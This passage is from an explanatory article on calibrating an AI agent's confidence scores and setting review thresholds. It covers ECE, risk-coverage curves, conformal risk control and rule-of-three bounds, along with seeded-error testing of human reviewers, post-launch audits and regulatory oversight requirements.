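|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 38 of 40 (95%) | 40 | 5.0% |
| 0.90 | 23 of 24 | 4 of 6 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 70 | 7.1% |
| 0.80 | 13 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 90 | 11.1% |
| 0.60 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 100 | 13.0% |

A reliability diagram plots success rate against stated confidence, so a perfectly calibrated agent's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the agent is overconfident at 0.98 and 0.80, exactly right at 0.90, and underconfident at 0.60.

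Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It sorts the $N$ cases into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence $\bar c_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$, weighting each bin by its number of cases $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert .$$

For the 100 refunds, the ECE is $0.4\times0.03+0.3\times0+0.2\times0.05+0.1\times0.10=0.032$. If the shop put all the cases in one bin, some of the overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel, and the ECE would drop to 0.012. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), it is also impossible to estimate this error reliably from a limited sample without assumptions about the data.

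A useless score can also have a perfect ECE, like the flat 0.80 the agent gave ten refunds in an earlier example. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that ECE tends to fall as the test set grows, which makes tests of different sizes hard to compare. It also notes that ECE hardly changes when small probabilities are wrong by a large factor. An agent that claims 99.9% and is right 99% of the time makes ten times as many errors as it claims, but this adds only 0.009 to its ECE.

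The main drawback of ECE for a gate is that it averages over every case, including those a person will check. With a threshold of 0.90, nearly two-thirds of the 0.032 ECE comes from refunds at 0.80 and 0.60, which a person always reviews. The damage from unreviewed refunds depends on the error rate among those that pass, which is 5 in 70. ECE and this error rate can differ a lot in practice. Hathidara's training greatly reduced calibration error, but over all steps the agent was still overconfident in its most confident bin, the one a strict gate relies on. By contrast, a gate in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) worked well with an ECE of 0.129. It passed 251 decisions, 69% of the total, and 250 of them were valid.

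AUROC for the 100 refunds is 0.71. It measures only how well confidence ranks correct actions above incorrect ones, so it can be high for a kind of action that the agent often gets wrong. AUROC is slightly higher among the large refunds, at 0.73, yet a threshold of 0.90 would pass 16 large refunds, four of them wrong, compared with 54 small ones, one of them wrong.

The last two columns of the table give the risk-coverage curve, which avoids both problems. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines coverage as the share of cases the model handles itself and selective risk as the error rate among those cases. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this area gives too much weight to the most confident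 errors, and the replacement metric it proposes changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. A company that will use one threshold can skip the area and look at the curve near that threshold.

The shop should repeat all of this for each type of action. ECE is 0.06 for small refunds and 0.25 for large ones. It is only 0.03 for both together because the agent's underconfidence about most small refunds offsets its overconfidence about large ones. If a small refund averages $30 and a large one $400, the four large errors account for $1,600 of the $1,630 that a gate at 0.90 would lose. The breakdown needs far more than 100 cases, however, because two errors in ten large refunds are compatible with a true error rate from about 6% to 51%.

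Steps within a task are not independent, so a thousand steps from 30 long tasks provide only 30 independent outcomes. Error margins should therefore come from resampling whole tasks, as Hathidara did in the live experiments. The company should also report the share of tasks with at least one wrong unreviewed action, since one such action may be enough to do harm.

### Setting the threshold with a margin for chance

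A gate at 0.98 has an error rate of 5% in the table, but that figure is based on only two errors, and the shop would be choosing the threshold after seeing them. The error rate on new refunds could easily be higher. To check the threshold, the shop needs a separate set of labelled cases and an upper bound on the error rate that accounts for chance.

Geifman and El-Yaniv calculate this limit from the binomial distribution. If $k$ of $n$ passed cases are wrong, the limit $b$ is the error rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only $\delta$:

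$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta .$$

With 10 errors in 1,000 passed cases and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is about 1.7%, compared with the 1% observed. Their algorithm searches for the threshold that passes the most cases while keeping the limit below a target. It uses a smaller $\delta$ for each threshold it tries, because each extra try raises the chance that some threshold meets the target only by luck.

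The paper tested this on an image classifier that was right about 93.5% of the time, using about 5,000 photographs to set the threshold and 5,000 others to check it. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the new photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. The error rate stayed below the calculated limit for all six targets tested.

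If none of $n$ cases contains an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. This comes from setting $(1-b)^n$, the chance of $n$ clean cases in a row at error rate $b$, to 0.05. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works for more than 30 cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit as $1-0.05^{1/n}$.

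A company therefore needs about 300 cases without an error to show that fewer than 1% of passed actions are wrong, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% are. A single error raises the second number to roughly 4,700. The cases must also involve the same kind of action the company wants to pass without review. A shop that handles 20 large refunds a week would need almost three years to collect 3,000 of them, and by then it would probably have a different agent. No practical test can therefore justify skipping review for rare and expensive actions. Even REFLEX's one error in 251 decisions is compatible with a true error rate of almost 2%, and its paper says the results are no guarantee.

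Some targets are out of reach for any gate that escalates only a few cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for checking this beforehand. If the agent is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all cases and the company will accept a share $\alpha$ among passed ones, it must escalate at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The shop's agent gets 13% of refunds wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% among the refunds it doesn't escalate, the shop would have to escalate at least 8.4% of all refunds, even if the confidence score ranked every wrong refund below every correct one. The actual score mixes correct and wrong refunds, so the shop has to escalate 60%. A better score could close most of the gap between 60% and 8.4%, but getting below 8.4% would require a more accurate agent.

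Conformal risk control sets thresholds slightly differently. In the original version (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Conformal Risk Control*, 2022), a company with $n$ labelled actions could choose the lowest threshold at which the number of errors that pass the gate, plus one, is no more than $\alpha(n+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. With 999 labelled actions and a 1% target, at most nine errors may pass. The guarantee holds on average over many such calibrations, so any one threshold may do worse than the target.

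The method also limits the wrong actions that pass as a share of all proposed actions, which is easy to confuse with the error rate among passed actions. It requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The number of wrong actions that pass meets this condition, but the error rate among passed actions can rise. If 5 of 100 passed actions are wrong and a stricter threshold blocks 50 of the correct ones, that rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

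The difference affects *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), which builds a system for phone agents on this method. *CORA* states that a setting of 0.01 keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous ones on average, but its equations divide by all the actions the agent proposes. If the gate passed only one action in ten, up to 10% of the passed actions could be harmful without exceeding the limit. A company can use either measure, as long as it knows which one it has. Total damage depends on the harmful share of all proposed actions, while the case for leaving passed actions unchecked depends on the harmful share of those passed.

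Both methods can only choose among the scores the agent gives. With the refunds in the table, no threshold passes more than 40 but fewer than 70. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same problem with a model that stated its confidence in coarse steps.

Thresholds can also differ within an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold and error budget for each part of a tool call, such as its target, credentials and content. A payment's recipient could then have a stricter threshold than its reference line. For multi-step tasks, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead tests each threshold on complete robot tasks, because one doubtful action can spoil those that follow.

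All these limits assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones (exchangeability). Kotte moved thresholds between datasets on which the model's overall error rate exceeded the target, and 14 of 16 thresholds failed to keep the error rate within the target on the new dataset.

### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

None of this measures what reviewers do. Researchers often simulate reviewers, as in the CoDoC study, by using past human decisions wherever the AI would defer. But people made those decisions with a different screen and workload, and without knowing that an AI had deferred. Such a simulation would not have shown the rise in missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found when the AI deferred. And for many agents no past decisions exist, since few companies have records of how often employees approve a wrong database command when an AI recommends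 it.

The shop can run a trial with three arms instead. In the first, employees decide refund requests without the agent. In the second, the agent proposes an answer to every request and employees approve or reject each one. In the third, the gate is on, so employees see only the proposals with confidence below the threshold. Every arm gets the same mix of requests with known answers, and the shop pays no refunds based on the trial's decisions.

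Comparing the first two arms shows whether the agent's proposals help employees or mislead them. Comparing the last two shows how much time the gate saves and how many extra errors, if any, it lets through. The main result should be how many wrong refunds would have gone out per 1,000 requests, whether they passed the gate or an employee approved them. The shop should also measure staff time, delays and how many correct refunds employees rejected.

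Jabbour and colleagues' trial is a useful template. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, randomly assigned clinicians to the two forms of AI help, and used a statistical model that accounted for repeated decisions by the same clinician on the same patients. The shop can improve on their fixed order of cases by randomly assigning employees to all three arms, or by having each employee work in every arm in a random order.

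The workload has to be realistic too. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the catch rate fell as the number of prompts grew, so a trial of ten requests in a quiet room would probably overstate the catch rate in actual use. Employees should work normal shifts with the usual interruptions and targets, and the share of wrong proposals in the queue should match the share expected in use.

Such a trial is large but feasible. In the earlier payment example, 3.5% of payments go out wrong with the gate. If reviewers checked every payment and caught errors at the same rate, about 1.9% would. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company needs about 1,600 payments in each arm, and more if reviewers differ widely from one another.

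### How precise is a catch rate?

The trial will produce few natural errors in the queue, so the company can add seeded ones to measure the catch rate. Seeded errors don't count towards the total number of wrong refunds, because the company decided how many to add. The table shows the 95% range for the true catch rate when reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors.

| Seeded errors | Stopped | Range for the true catch rate |
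|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

The number of seeded errors needed depends on the decision. In the payment example, reviewing the doubtful group pays for itself if the reviewer catches at least a quarter of the errors, so even 20 seeded errors would be enough to decide. Choosing between two approval screens with catch rates of 60% and 65% would take well over a thousand seeded errors for each screen.

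These ranges assume that each result is independent. That is reasonable for Anthropic's study, in which each tester saw one planted command. Its 143 catches out of 1,053 give a range of about 11.6% to 15.8%. If a company has ten reviewers who each see 20 seeded errors, the 200 results are not independent, because a careless reviewer will miss many errors. If results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 give about as much information as 69 independent ones.

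A company can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers reject 120 wrong payments in a month and stop 30 of 50 seeded errors. The queue then held about $120/0.6=200$ wrong payments, and reviewers approved about 80 of them. If the catch rate could be between 46% and 72%, the number approved could be between about 46 and 140.

### Planted threats at airports

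Airport security has used seeded errors for decades. Its threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual, then learns from a message that the threat was artificial or that they missed one. This gives the airport a running catch rate and gives screeners practice at finding threats they almost never see in real bags.

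Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied when such data are good enough to judge one screener. They recommended pooling data to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of pictures that represents the real threats. An object's angle, the items on top of it and the clutter in the bag all affect how hard it is to see, so two screeners' catch rates may differ only because they were shown different pictures.

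Planting threats may also improve detection. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, had 125 new US screeners search simulated bags. The screeners detected threats better when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. They also did better on a block with few threats when it followed a block with many threats and full feedback. This agrees with Becker and colleagues' experiment with extra targets. However, the screeners were taking a final evaluation, so they may have been unusually careful.

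The main objection to planted threats is that screeners may catch real threats at a different rate. If the planted pictures look artificial, or screeners have seen them before, the measured catch rate will be too high. If the library lacks a new type of bomb, the results don't show how well screeners would detect it. Screeners who expect a test every hour may also search harder than they would without one.

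A review queue has the same weaknesses. The best source of seeded errors is probably the agent's own past mistakes, with the names and amounts changed but the agent's original argument kept. Clumsy invented errors would be too easy to spot. If the company stops seeding errors after the trial, it shouldn't assume that the catch rate will last. Adding 50 seeded errors to a queue of 1,000 payments raises the workload by only 5%, provided that the software blocks each one even if the reviewer approves it, and reveals that it was seeded before anyone contacts a customer.

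### Auditing what passes

After launch, the labels for actions that skip the queue have to come from random audits, because errors seeded in the queue give no information about those actions. Suppose 9,000 payments skip the queue each month and the company audits 2% of them, or 180. If 3% of the 9,000 are wrong, the company should find about 5 errors. If a new type of payment has raised the rate to 8.4%, as in the earlier example, it should find about 15. An alarm set at 10 or more errors would miss that increase in about 6% of months and give a false alarm in just under 5% of normal months.

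The same audit can also show that the problem is with the new type of payment. About 36 of the 180 audited payments would be of that type, and around 11 of those would be wrong, compared with 4 of the other 144.

Auditors should decide each case without seeing the agent's confidence or its argument, and they should have more time and evidence than an ordinary reviewer. Otherwise they will repeat the reviewers' mistakes, and a low error rate may only mean the auditors trusted the agent too. Even if an audit costs three times as much as a review, 180 audits cost 5,400, a tenth of the damage that the undetected errors do in a normal month.

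A company will often want to audit expensive actions more heavily, which distorts the raw error rate. Suppose it audits 1% of 8,000 small payments and finds 2 errors in 80, and audits 10% of 1,000 large ones and finds 6 errors in 100. The raw rate is 8 in 180, or 4.4%. Weighting corrects this, with each audited small payment counting 100 times and each large one 10 times:

$$2\times100+6\times10=260.$$

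The estimate is therefore 260 wrong payments among 9,000, or 2.9%. It is rough, because one more error among the small payments would have raised it to 360. The weighting works only if every passed action has some chance of being selected.

### When to reduce autonomy and when to retest

The company should decide before launch how it will respond to a bad audit, because people under pressure can easily explain away a bad month. For example, it could send all payments of one type to a person if their error rate exceeds the limit, or immediately after a single severe error. It should restore the agent's autonomy only after seeing new evidence, such as enough error-free cases to satisfy the rule of three, rather than just a month without problems.

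Checking the audits often creates a statistical problem, because each look is another opportunity for a false alarm. Tests for continuous monitoring solve this by treating the results as a series of bets. Suppose the acceptable error rate is 3%. The company starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.94 after each clean audit and by 2.94 after each wrong one, and acts if the stake reaches 20. If the true rate is 3% or lower, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone looks. If the rate is 8.4%, the stake gets there after roughly 100 audits on average, a little over half a month's worth. (After a long clean spell the stake is tiny, so the company should restart the test regularly and accept the same small risk of a false alarm each time.)

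*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses bets like these to choose the threshold itself. Its main example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of a model's released answers to fail an automatic check of doses and guidelines. The method keeps a separate bet for each possible threshold and uses the most permissive one that has proved safe so far. It was the only one of ten methods that stayed within the limit and kept releasing answers in every test. However, it requires an automatic check of the answers, which most agents' payments and emails don't have.

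As Khosravi and Huo also point out, a test calibrated on one version of a model doesn't carry over to the next. A company should therefore retest after any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the policy. It can start by running the new version on its labelled cases and comparing the two versions' error rates among passed actions, for each type of action. Until it has audited enough of the new version's actions, it would be sensible to raise the threshold and audit a larger share. A company that rents its agent should also ask the provider for a fixed version, so that the model can't change without a retest.

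The reviewers and any new approval screen also need retesting. A better model may make fewer mistakes but produce more persuasive explanations for them, and testing reviewers with errors copied from the old model wouldn't reveal this.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls "automation bias", and must be able to disregard or reverse that output. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but probably not paying refunds.

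These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, had postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a training course and an on-screen warning, though a lesson about automation bias only partly helped the students in Skitka's experiment. Other parts of the Act require providers to state the system's accuracy and monitor it after sale, but reviewers may still approve most of an accurate agent's mistakes.

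Medical-device guidance comes closer to whole-system testing. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), by regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, recommends focusing on how people and the AI perform together, not just the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on how they will test planned updates to an AI device, which is a formal version of a retesting trigger.

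The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends having at least 15 people from each group of users try a device under realistic conditions. A test of that size is a sensible way to find confusing buttons, its main purpose, but is far too small to establish what share of errors users catch. If each of the 15 saw one planted error and all of them caught it, the true share of missed errors could still be as high as 18%.
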